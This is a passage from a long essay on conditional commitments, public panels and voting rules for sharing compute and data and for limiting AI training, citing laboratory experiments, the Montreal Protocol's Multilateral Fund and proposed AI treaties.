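Under this theorem, good outcomes are possible but not guaranteed. In the pool of three, the states could end up giving 3 each or 1 each. Two of them could even give 3 while the third gives 1, because the two would still get the 2.5 they would have had anyway.

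The other theorem considers groups of parties that change their schedules together. The outcomes that survive such changes are exactly those in the core, where no coalition gains by leaving. If two states give 3 and the third gives 1, the two could agree to give 2 each instead. The pool would then hold 5 and each of the two would get 3 instead of 2.5, so the original outcome is not in the core. The outcome where all three give 3 is in the core, because each gets 4.5 and no state or pair could get that much per member on its own.

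The plan with the highest total payoff is not always in the core. In one of Heitzig's examples, three countries cut emissions, and the country that can cut most cheaply also suffers least from climate change. The plan that maximises their combined welfare has this country make the largest cut, which lowers its payoff from 5.5 to 0. Heitzig writes that an ordinary equilibrium could still sustain the plan, but the first theorem rules that out on these figures, because the country would do better with no mechanism.

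A state with cheap hydropower and little use for AI could be in the same position in a compute pool. The others would then have to pay it to make a large contribution. Ghidoni et al. note in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* that side payments can in principle promote cooperation when countries differ in this way.

Schedules can also link different goods. Heitzig shows this with the package that the G7 countries agreed in Bonn in 1978, after making at least 22 separate demands on one another. Eight promises would have been enough:

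- The United States would reduce its oil imports and free its oil price if France cut tariffs.
- France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth.
- Germany would raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs.
- Britain would cut tariffs if Japan both raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus.
- Japan would raise its growth if Canada did the same.
- Canada would raise its growth if the United States acted on both oil and inflation.
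- The United States would act on inflation, and Japan on its surplus, without conditions.

Dropping any one conditional promise would have undone all the others, leaving only the two unconditional ones. The leaders did not use such a mechanism; this is a reconstruction from the negotiating records. But the chip holder, the site holder and the data holder of the earlier example could form a similar ring. The chip holder would deliver chips if the site had power, the site holder would connect the power if the data holder's records were available, and the data holder would release its records if the chips arrived.

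### How parties could find the right promises

Heitzig also proves that parties can reach the core without negotiating, by revising their schedules one at a time and taking one turn each. They start with schedules that promise nothing extra. On its turn, a party finds the combination it likes best among those the others' schedules currently offer. It then submits the most generous schedule that leaves it exactly as well off as in that combination.

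In the pool of three, the other two states are offering only 1 each when the first state moves, so it can get at most 2.5. It then offers to give any amount that still leaves it with 2.5. The second state uses this offer to get about 3.4, then offers to give any amount that still leaves it with that much. The last state uses both offers to get about 6.9. The outcome is in the core, but the last state takes more than four-fifths of the gain.

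Heitzig accepts that this is unrealistic, because a party that moved early would notice that it could have offered less and kept more. In a second version, each party submits a random blend of the generous schedule and an all-or-nothing promise. Heitzig simulated 100 such negotiations over emissions, each lasting 30 rounds, and nearly all came close to the core. It has been proven that the process settles in the core if it settles at all, but not that it always settles.

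Simple software agents did less well. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) had two agents learn by trial and error in a small emissions game. The agents got about half of the possible gain from cooperating, even though the best pair of promises was easy to calculate. Heitzig and colleagues blame the learning algorithm, which competition organisers had supplied. The result is weak evidence of how today's far more capable AI agents would do.

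### Would the others really walk away?

With a fourth state in the pool, full cooperation means each gives 4, so the pool holds 16 and each state gets 8. Suppose three states have promised to give 4 if everybody does and 1 otherwise, and the fourth refuses. If the three keep their promise, all four states get 3.5, and the holdout would have done better by joining.

But the three can get 5.5 each instead of 3.5 by making a new deal among themselves to give 3 each. The holdout still gives 1 and gets 9.5, more than the 8 it would have had by joining. It will therefore stay out if it expects the others to make this new deal, and the original promise fails even though it is clear.

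The temptation grows with the size of the pool.

| States in the pool | Each state's payoff without a deal | Each state's payoff in full cooperation | Payoff of one holdout if the rest regroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 50 | 81.5 |

Once one state leaves, the next faces the same choice. With these payoffs, a member of any group larger than three gains by leaving if the rest would regroup. A pool of ten could shrink until three members give 3 each and seven outsiders give 1 each, for a total of 16 instead of 100. A different payoff formula could change the size of the remaining group, but members of a large pool would still have a reason to leave.

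Heitzig's theorems avoid this problem because the parties submit their schedules once and cannot revise them after seeing who has refused. But parliaments can amend laws, and companies can sign new contracts. A group that wants its threat to be credible must therefore make regrouping difficult, for example by giving a standing body the power to enforce the condition.

It could also stop publishing everything and shut out anyone who has not contributed. A holdout would then have only its own computing time and get 0.5, so the others could punish it without hurting themselves. But this would deny the benefits to states too poor to contribute.

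A participation threshold lets a deal go ahead once enough parties join, without requiring all of them. The members of a four-state pool could agree to give 4 if all four join, 3 if only three join, and 1 otherwise. If each state has a one in ten chance of dropping out for domestic reasons, such as an election, the average payoff per state is about 7.3, against 6.5 if the deal needs all four. But a state can also stay out deliberately and still benefit, and if one does, the average falls to about 5.7. A high threshold therefore makes sense only when free-riding is a greater danger than accidental refusal.

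Arranging the commitments also takes resources. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) models a population in which people copy successful behaviour. Some ask the other members of a group to commit in advance and join only if enough of them do. This produces a high level of cooperation as long as arranging the commitment takes few resources compared with cooperating. The legal work for a large compute pool would probably cost little next to the chips, but for a small data-sharing project it could cost more than the data are worth.

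### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, ran the first experiment with such a mechanism, on 195 people, mainly students, at Heidelberg University. Groups of five stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or put into a project. Each time someone put in their 10 points, all five received 6. In some groups, people decided whether to give. In others, each person stated how many other members would have to give before they did, and the computer found the largest number of givers that satisfied everybody's condition.

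When everyone knew all the payoffs, 93 per cent of people contributed in the second ten rounds with conditional promises, compared with 60 per cent without them. Reischmann also ran groups in which each member had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew which members these were. Among the people who stood to gain, 81 per cent contributed with conditional promises and 53 per cent without.

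The holdout problem appeared here too. If all five members gave, each got 30 points. If only four gave, they got 24 each and the fifth got 34. The four had little reason to stop giving, since they would then have got only 10 each. In the later rounds with known payoffs, four or five members gave 96 per cent of the time, so an average of 93 per cent means that some groups put up with a holdout. When payoffs were hidden, cooperation collapsed in the last rounds. Reischmann thinks that some people tried to free-ride when others had promised to give only if everyone did, and so nobody gave.

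*Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a joint contribution went ahead only if every group member consented. In Istanbul, 96 students played ten rounds in groups of four, and each received 20 points a round. Each point put into the shared project returned 0.4 points to every member. Students decided whether to consent and chose what to give if anyone refused. The joint contribution was all 20 of each student's points in half of the groups and 10 in the rest.

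Although about 80 per cent of students consented in the first round of both versions, ten of the 12 groups with the full contribution reached agreement in more than half of the rounds, compared with five of the 12 with the smaller one. Some students in the second version refused to consent and then voluntarily gave more than 10 points, apparently to show the others that the group could do better. A modest target may therefore be harder to agree on than an ambitious one, at least when everyone can see what the ambitious one would bring.

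The students also learned to penalise refusal. In the first round, between 15 and roughly 20 per cent of them consented but chose to give nothing if anyone refused. By the tenth round, more than half did so. They were learning to walk away, as the promise in the four-state pool requires, but they could not sign a new deal without the holdout.

A conditional promise can also specify an amount. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) let participants offer to give a set number of units if the group's total reached a certain level. When payoffs were known, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could have helped one member without hurting another. When payoffs were hidden, contributions were fairly high and did not fall over time, as they usually do in such experiments.

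*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the theory to parties that contribute several things at once and do not know one another's preferences. In each round, every party makes two statements of the form "we will give this much if the others give at least that much in total". The mechanism selects a combination of contributions that fits at least one statement from each party. If there is none, each party does what it would do without a deal. The selected outcome then replaces both of each party's statements and becomes the starting point for the next round.

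With two statements, a party can protect the current deal while proposing a better one. In the pool of three, each state could say that it will give 1 if the others give 2 in total, or 2 if they give 4. If the mechanism selects the second combination, each state gets 4 instead of 2.5, and the states can propose giving 3 each in the next round. If a state then tries to give less, the others' conditions fail and everyone returns to giving 1. With only one statement each, the group could get stuck at 2 each, because proposing more would put the existing deal at risk.

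Oechssler proves that this process leads to Pareto optimal outcomes if the parties avoid statements that would leave them worse off if the others did not change theirs, and statements that the others could exploit. Reischmann's data support only part of this assumption. More than 90 per cent of participants' choices were sensible responses to the previous round, but only about half were also safe from exploitation. The groups whose choices settled still reached efficient outcomes. Oechssler calls the 2026 paper very preliminary and warns that the process may be slow in some games.

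Larger groups have used the mechanism too. Oechssler mentions an experiment in which it worked with groups of 15, and a fundraiser for Ukraine. The fundraiser, which raised more than €60,000, asked people to promise an amount if enough others promised at least as much. For example, someone might offer €50 if at least 50 people did the same.

The main reason to be careful about applying these laboratory results to governments and companies is that they can break their promises. In the laboratory, the computer carried out the promises, so nobody could break one.

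### Treaties, compacts and pledges

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach 55 per cent of emissions without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold reassured the early members that they would not act alone, but it also gave leverage to the last country they needed.

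An "I will if you will" clause usually makes membership conditional on others joining, but not the amount that each member gives. The Paris Agreement of 2015 met its threshold for taking effect, 55 countries and 55 per cent of world emissions, in less than a year, but each country chooses its own target.

In the United States, states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. As Gürdal and colleagues explain, the promise takes effect only when the member states have at least 270 electors, which is enough to decide the election. Holdouts are less of a problem here than in a compute pool, because states outside the compact cannot change the result once its members control a majority of electors.

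Heitzig and colleagues propose that countries use conditional laws for climate policy, without first signing a treaty. Suppose country A passes a law to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D then pass laws to cut 8 each if world cuts reach 30. The four promises add up to 34, so all the conditions hold and all four countries are bound. Citizens could go to court if their government broke its word. The same method could work for chips or data if outsiders could check what each party had delivered.

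The Paris Agreement already allows countries to make conditional pledges, but Heitzig and colleagues find that few countries make them and that most of these pledges are too vague to have much effect. A pledge that depends on "adequate international support", for example, does not specify how much support would trigger it.

Conditional pledges may also do less to win public support abroad. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments on public opinion in ten countries with high emissions. Only unconditional pledges by a foreign government increased people's support for ambitious policy. Heitzig and colleagues expect campaigners to find a conditional law easier to promote at home, because it protects their country from acting alone. Both could be true, since the experiments tested reactions to another country's pledge, while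 Heitzig and colleagues consider reactions to a country's own law. A government might therefore combine a small unconditional contribution with a larger conditional one.

Pledges that do not bind anyone seem to achieve much less. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* reports a laboratory test in which climate pledges and other well-known voluntary tools failed to cut emissions. This does not contradict the Heidelberg and Istanbul experiments, because participants there could not withdraw from a promise once its conditions were met.

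Another approach is to tie contributions to something that outsiders want. A chip supplier could sell only to states that contribute to a common pool, much as the United States has attached security conditions to its exports. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studies a similar link between trade and contributions to a global public good. In theory, the link at best creates a coordination game, in which a party gains by joining only if others join. In the paper's experiment, the link helped or hurt depending on how much the parties gained from trade compared with the public good.

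Penalties can also use up the gains from cooperation. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a club modelled on a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members that cut emissions penalise countries that do not. The club increased cooperation but not the total surplus. States that withhold chips to make others contribute to a pool should count the lost sales as a cost.

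### When commitments clash

A party can also use a conditional promise to demand a larger share. In the pool of three, one state could make a binding promise to give 2 if both others give 3, and 1 otherwise. If the others accept, the pool holds 8, and the first state gets 6 while the others get 3.5 each. They would get only 3 each by cooperating without the first state, so they do better by accepting.

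But a second state may have the same idea. If both make this demand, each waits for the other to give 3, and neither ever does. Everyone gives 1 and gets 2.5, although all three would have preferred to give 3 each and get 4.5. Both demands are rational, but neither state learned in time what the other had done.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers this danger for advanced AI systems, which might be able to make commitments that people cannot. One example is dividing compute among stakeholders. Two AI agents choose the procedures they will follow and then bargain. If one has locked in a demand for at least half of the resource and the other a demand for 70 per cent, the talks fail and each takes its outside option, which may be conflict.

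An agent can make its demands depend on what it learns about the other. It might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on half. This avoids some clashes but rewards agents for appearing unwilling to yield. DiGiovanni points out that an agent may even choose not to look at the other's commitments for a while, to show that an early demand will not influence it. If both do this, they may commit to incompatible demands before seeing each other's.

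This is a conceptual model with no data behind it. It assumes that there are only two agents, that every commitment is fully credible, and that neither side has private information. Companies and governments do have private information, which would probably make clashes more likely.

Simultaneous submission in Heitzig's mechanism prevents anyone from rushing to commit first, but the danger remains because the parties cannot correct a demand after seeing the others'. Oechssler's repeated version lets them try again, provided that the chips and money are still available.

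The parties could also write a fallback into their promises. For example, a state in the pool might add that it will give 2 if both others give at least 2. If two states made the same greedy demand and the third gave 2, all three would then still reach a deal at 2 each, worth 4 to each. But the fallback weakens the demand, because the others can now give 2 instead of 3 and get 4 instead of 3.5. DiGiovanni mentions a separate renegotiation clause that applies only under certain conditions. It could take effect only when two firm demands clash, so that it would not help a party that had made no demand. Both sides would need to include it before they locked in their demands.

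## What can a public panel promise, and when is it believed?

Parties that make conditional promises need someone to check whether the conditions hold and to withhold the benefit if they don't. When the parties do this themselves, they may find it easier to regroup and excuse a holdout. They can instead give the job to a public panel, a standing body that acts for the public or for all members under conditions it announces in advance. Some panels can only advise, while others allocate computing time or pay out money.

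### What each kind of panel can bind itself to

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can only advise. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. An advisory panel can commit itself to a timetable, a method and rules on conflicts of interest. It has nothing to withhold from governments, but they can write its findings into their own promises, for instance by agreeing to tighten a limit if the panel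 reports a certain danger.

Other panels compare researchers' applications and decide who gets time on public computers, such as those of Europe's EuroHPC programme. They can promise to apply their published criteria and honour the hours they grant, but only on machines their funders have already bought. They can easily refuse an applicant when researchers request more hours than are available, because the hours go to another applicant.

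The Multilateral Fund has money to help developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer and cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. Governments created it under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987. Its board, the Executive Committee, consists of seven developed and seven developing countries. The UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* gives the board the power to write the eligibility criteria and to approve country plans and larger projects. The board can therefore sign an agreement to pay a government in instalments as it meets its targets, provided donors keep supplying the money.

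Citizens' panels usually have the least power of any party. Organisers choose the members by lot, experts brief them, and the members make recommendations to the government that convened them. They can promise to deliberate in public and explain their conclusions, but only the government can promise to act on those conclusions. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention unfiltered. He later rejected some, and his government weakened others. People deciding whether to join such a panel should therefore look mainly at what the government has bound itself to do afterwards.

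### Four datasets and one promise

In an invented example, a panel has computing time to give away and wants four data holders to open one dataset each. Opening a dataset costs its holder $15 million, and each dataset opened by another holder is worth $4 million to that holder. The panel promises each holder compute worth $12 million, but only if all four open their datasets. The holders sign up first and publish nothing until the panel confirms that everyone has signed.

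If all four open their data, each gains 12 from the others' data and 12 in compute, and loses 15, for a net gain of 9. Now suppose one refuses to sign.

| What happens | Each of the other three | The holdout |
|---|---|---|
| All four open and the panel delivers | 9 | no holdout |
| One stays out and the panel serves the other three anyway | 5 | 12 |
| One stays out, the panel refuses and nobody publishes | 0 | 0 |
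| Three publish too early, and the panel then refuses | −7 | 12 |

The last row shows that if the three publish before the panel has confirmed, a refusal hurts only them, and the holdout still benefits from their data.

Even with the right order, the panel has good reason to give way and accept three datasets. Opening a dataset costs 15 and gives the other holders only 12 between them, so the panel must also care about outside researchers who could use the data. Those researchers are better off with three open datasets than with none, and the three willing holders would rather have 5 each than nothing. A holder who foresees this stays out, because it gets 12 by staying out and 9 by joining.

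A panel willing to settle for three datasets may get none. If holders expect it to give compute to anyone who opens a dataset, however few do, each compares compute worth 12 with a cost of 15 and decides not to open.

A holder who expects the other three to sign will join if it thinks the chance that the panel will refuse is more than one in four. If that chance is p, staying out is worth 12 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 9 for joining. So the holder may join even if it thinks the panel would probably give way.

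The panel could also avoid having to refuse by offering each holder compute worth more than 15, so that opening is worthwhile whatever the others do, but this takes at least 60 in compute instead of 48. Penalising only the holdout would use less compute. A holder gains 3 by staying out, so the panel can deter it by barring it from later computing time worth more than that, and still serve the others. This resembles the graduated penalties that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which Garrido-Merchán applies to shared AI resources. Such a penalty suits a panel that allocates computing time regularly, because the holdout will probably want to apply again.

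### What makes a refusal believable

A panel that can't single out the holdout depends on being believed. Published criteria help, because a government that asks for special terms knows that other parties can look up the standard ones and see whether the panel has made an exception. According to the Multilateral Fund (2025), a country that used less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment in the reference years can receive $135,000 towards a 10 per cent cut, and one that used between 300 and 360 tonnes can receive $360,000. In return, a country must commit to the cut without asking for more money, and must report how it used each instalment when it requests the next.

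There are no published amounts, however, for countries that used more than 25,000 tonnes for servicing. The board decides those case by case. Refusal by these countries would do the most harm to the climate, so the board is under the most pressure in the cases where the rules constrain it least.

A panel with a fixed mandate is in the same position as Schelling's buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price. If its founding text forbids it to release compute to fewer than four holders, the holdout gains nothing by arguing with the panel and must persuade whoever wrote the text to change it. A panel that writes its own criteria, as the Multilateral Fund's board does, is less protected from this pressure. But the board must report every year to a meeting of all the treaty's members, who can object if it has been too generous.

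Independence matters because once one holder has stayed out, all four want the panel to give way, and a panel made up of the data holders would always do so. Ostrom also found that lasting institutions let the people affected by the rules take part in changing them. The panel can meet both conditions if the holders vote on the rule before the round but not on how the panel applies it. In advance, each holder would choose a strict rule, which gives each of them 9. Under a lenient rule, one holder would stay out and get 12 while the other three got 5 each, an average of 6.75, and no holder could be sure of being the one that stayed out.

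The UN panel's rules aim for this kind of independence. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Multilateral Fund's board has no independent members. Governments sit on it and defend their own interests, so it relies on balance instead.

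That balance comes from the voting rule. The board first seeks consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of both the developed and the developing countries. With all 14 voting, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore stop a payment, and neither group can approve one alone. UNEP's *Executive Committee* describes the rule as a way to keep either donors or recipients from dominating the Fund.

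How a panel's voting rules affect its credibility depends on what happens when its members can't agree. A country receives its next instalment from the Fund only after the board approves it, so a deadlock means no money. If payments continued until the board voted to stop them, the same majority requirements would make them very hard to stop. The panel with the four data holders should likewise withhold compute unless its members vote to release it.

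Paying in instalments also lets the board withhold part of the money instead of all of it. UNEP records that, for one group of phase-out plans, countries had to spend 20 per cent of one instalment before they received the next. They also had to leave at least 10 per cent of the money for servicing refrigeration equipment until the last instalment. A threat to withhold that last 10 per cent is easier to believe than a threat to cancel a national programme.

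A panel is more credible still if it has refused before. In 2009 the board imposed the penalty clauses in its agreements in two cases of non-compliance, and it approved 222 projects and activities in the same period (Multilateral Fund, 2009). Two penalties are few, but the number doesn't show whether most countries were complying or the board was overlooking failures. The board was certainly mild about late paperwork. At one meeting that year, countries had submitted only 23 of the 73 instalment requests due, and the board decided to send letters.

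Whether a panel gains by building such a record depends on how long it expects to exist. Suppose it runs one round a year. If it accepts three datasets, holders keep opening three each year. If it refuses in the first year, it gets nothing that year, but holders believe it and open four in every later year. Over three years, accepting yields nine datasets and refusing yields eight. Over ten years, accepting yields 30 and refusing yields 36. A short mandate can therefore make a panel lenient even if all its members are independent.

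### The money behind the promise

The data holders must also believe that the compute will arrive, because they cannot take their data back once it is published. Suppose the panel delivers compute worth 12 to each holder in equal monthly parts over a year. A holder loses 15 by publishing and gains 12 from the others' data, so it needs at least three months of compute to break even. If the panel might lose its funding, it could reserve three months of computing time before anyone publishes, or its funders could commit to giving three months' notice before they withdraw.

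The Multilateral Fund shows how far a panel's promises depend on its funders. Its donors renew its budget every three years, while the treaty's schedule for cutting HFCs runs to 2047. In 2007 the treaty's members agreed that funding for an earlier phase-out should be stable and sufficient. For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, as allAfrica later reported. This was 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years, a figure from KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

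Only $360 million of the new budget is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over. A year earlier, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, urged the board to spend more in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), calling underspending a missed opportunity rather than prudence. A careful board can weaken its own position, because donors may treat unspent money as a reason to give less.

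Donors to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund have been better at paying their pledges than at pledging what experts say is needed. By May 2009 they had paid about 95 per cent of their pledges for 1991 to 2008. KT Press reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Fund's conditions were not the only cause, because industry also found substitutes, but three-year budgets evidently did not stop developing countries from joining the treaty.

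### A council for relaxing limits on AI training

A panel could also keep a restriction in place until it is safe to relax. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines an imagined agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap would rise in steps as certain conditions were met. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot physically stop one another from breaking the agreement, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

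Such conditions have little precedent. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and none specifies the circumstances in which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for lifting limits on AI developers by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much control they leave to each state, and whether similar conditions have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, because the danger may not have passed by then and developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the time to prepare. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and national sovereignty the next most, assuming that governments willing to sign would already fear AI about as much as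 they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

Relying on a council of AI safety experts to decide when to relax the limits could be more accurate than setting a date, and the signatories could require its approval for any relaxation. They might ask it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But a government could disagree with the answer, since it might worry more about mass unemployment than the council does or be more willing to take risks. Governments would see a binding judgement on so broad a question as a loss of sovereignty, and some would refuse to sign. Giving the council more power may therefore reduce the number of states that accept its judgement.

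The signatories could instead list specific problems in advance and let the council judge only whether someone has solved them. One such problem is to prove mathematically that an AI system will meet certain safety requirements. Another is to build a system that well-rewarded testers can't get to produce harmful content in a fixed time. Narrow questions leave less room for dispute, but a system can pass the test and still be unsafe. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

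Finke's own recommendation gives the experts less power. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to accept them. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would prevent the organisation from imposing conditions that some states consider far too lax or too strict.

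It also gives leverage to any state that wants the limits gone. If the agreement ends unless the signatories renew it, such a state can reject every proposed condition, oppose the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that consent from only some signatories could be enough. That would stop a single state from blocking the next phase, but it might discourage states outside the chosen group from signing.

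The agreement would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory with a longer notice period might fall behind before it was free to respond. Four months is rather short for a treaty. In a set of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

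| Agreement | How a state can leave |
|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| New START (2010) | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months' notice, but not during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement | One year's notice, after three years in force |
| Ozone treaties | One year's notice, after four years in force |
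| Finke's proposed AI agreement | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events |

A short notice period for withdrawal makes joining safer, but it also makes the other members' promises worth less. With four months' notice, each state can count on the others' restraint for only four months. A state could also prepare its exit in secret and give notice when it was nearly ready, although large clusters are hard to hide. If the signatories could reliably detect new clusters early, they would need less protection from surprise and could accept a longer notice period.

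Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty that limited missile defences, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. No state has left the ozone treaties. Finke would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up.

### Capture, mandate and rigidity

Parties have strong reasons to influence a panel that judges them. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not this makes AI safer. Others may try to keep limits that are no longer useful. Rules on conflicts of interest may not be enough. Within days of the UN panel's first report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

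The Multilateral Fund tries to prevent capture by balancing the two sides. This helps to stop one side from dominating, but it doesn't stop both sides from making a bargain at the expense of people who have no seat. Choosing members by lot makes it hard to influence them beforehand, though the organisers still choose the question and the experts. A panel can also gain by including the parties with the most to give. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July 2026, brings together heads of state and executives from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as Tanner and colleagues describe. It may be good at getting pledges from these companies, but it would be in a weak position to refuse their requests.

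Critics can also question a panel's right to decide. Governments answer to voters or at least to their own institutions, while a council of experts does not, and its refusal can seriously harm a country. Advisory panels avoid this objection because they decide nothing, and Finke avoids it by leaving the final decision to the signatories. The Multilateral Fund gets its authority from a treaty that its recipients have ratified. Recipients also hold half the seats on its board, and a developing country can ask the board to review decisions on its smaller projects. Even so, a mandate helps little unless the body has something it can withhold, as WHO had with its influenza samples.

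A panel's mandate can also run out. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the scientific panel's terms at a review in its 82nd session, so the panel cannot guarantee that it will still be reporting in a few years.

The strictness that makes a panel credible can also leave it with outdated rules. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol asked the Fund's board to write guidelines within two years for financing countries' HFC cuts. The board began discussing them in 2017 and agreed on them in December 2024. Requiring a majority of both donors and recipients protects each group from the other, but probably also slows agreement.

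A panel can reduce this problem by changing its rules for later rounds while refusing exceptions in the current one. The *Montreal Protocol* lets its members adjust limits on harmful chemicals after expert assessments, if they have seen the proposal six months in advance. They seek consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. In 2023, before finishing the full guidelines, the board also adopted interim principles for its payments to the refrigeration servicing sector and set 2028 as the date for revisiting them.

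AI leaves much less time. Finke points out that ozone damage built up slowly and steadily, whereas AI development is fast and accelerating, so Finke proposes applying the limits from the first day while the experts work out when to relax them. The same reasoning applies to sharing compute. A panel that took eight years to agree on how to allocate a set of chips would finish after they were obsolete. Such a panel would need simple interim rules, with a date for replacing them, before the first chips arrived.

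## Who gains when votes decide and the last deal stays in force?

The Multilateral Fund's board can approve a payment even if three of its 14 members object. In a body that votes, a party's share depends on what it could get elsewhere and also on how many votes a proposal needs, who writes it and what happens if it fails.

### One vote on one division

Suppose five states jointly own a computing cluster and must divide a year of its time, worth $100 million. In 1989 the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled votes on such divisions, extending Rubinstein's model to more than two parties. A random draw picks one member to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If it gets enough votes, it takes effect and the talks end. Otherwise another draw picks a proposer, and the delay makes everyone's share worth a little less.

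The five states are alike, so before any draw each can expect an average of $20 million. With a discount factor of 0.8, $20 million in the next round is worth $16 million now, so a state will vote for any proposal that gives it at least $16 million rather than wait.

Under majority rule the proposer needs two votes besides its own, so it gives two members $16 million each, gives the other two nothing and keeps $68 million. Under unanimity it has to pay all four $16 million each and keeps $36 million. With n members, q required votes and a discount factor of δ, the proposer's share is 1 − (q − 1) × δ/n.

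In two-party bargaining, the advantage of going first disappears as the loss from delay shrinks, but under majority rule it persists. Even if delay caused almost no loss, the proposer would keep about $60 million, because it needs only two of the others to vote for its proposal. Under unanimity, its share would fall to about $20 million, the same as everyone else's.

A good fallback can also hurt the party that has it. Suppose three states, A, B and C, vote only once, and a failed vote leaves B with 30, C with 10 and A with nothing. A proposes how to divide 100. Under unanimity it has to give B 30 and C 10. Under majority rule it needs only one other vote, so it gives C 10, keeps 90 and leaves B with nothing. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, study a longer game in which any failed vote may end the talks. In their model,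 a member with a better fallback always does better under unanimity, but can do worse under any rule that requires fewer votes.

In laboratory experiments, proposers get more than other members, but far less than the model predicts. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, the shortfall persisted in committees of five even after people had played the game many times. Their voting was much closer to the theory. In one experiment, about 90 per cent of votes were consistent with the rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as waiting, so proposers could probably have asked for more.

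When a randomly chosen member could amend a proposal before the vote, proposers took less and more members shared in the deal, but agreement took longer. Committees that needed a unanimous vote also took longer to agree than those that needed a majority, although in theory both kinds should agree at once.

These results depend on members ignoring what happened in earlier rounds. If members can reward and punish one another for past behavior, and enough of them are patient enough, almost any division is possible in theory. Members who will never meet again have little reason to keep track of how others behaved, but most bodies that run a shared resource meet every year.

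### When the last deal stands

In many of these bodies, the old terms continue if members can't agree on new ones, so a new proposal has to offer enough members more than they already have.

This could make the outcome very unequal. Suppose three states divide 60 units of computing time every year by majority vote, and state A currently has all 60. If the draw picks B to propose, B can offer C one unit and keep 59. C accepts because it has nothing under the current deal. The next year, A or C can do the same to B. The economist Tasos Kalandrakis showed in 2004 that this can be an equilibrium, in which whoever proposes takes everything and the others get nothing until they are drawn to propose.

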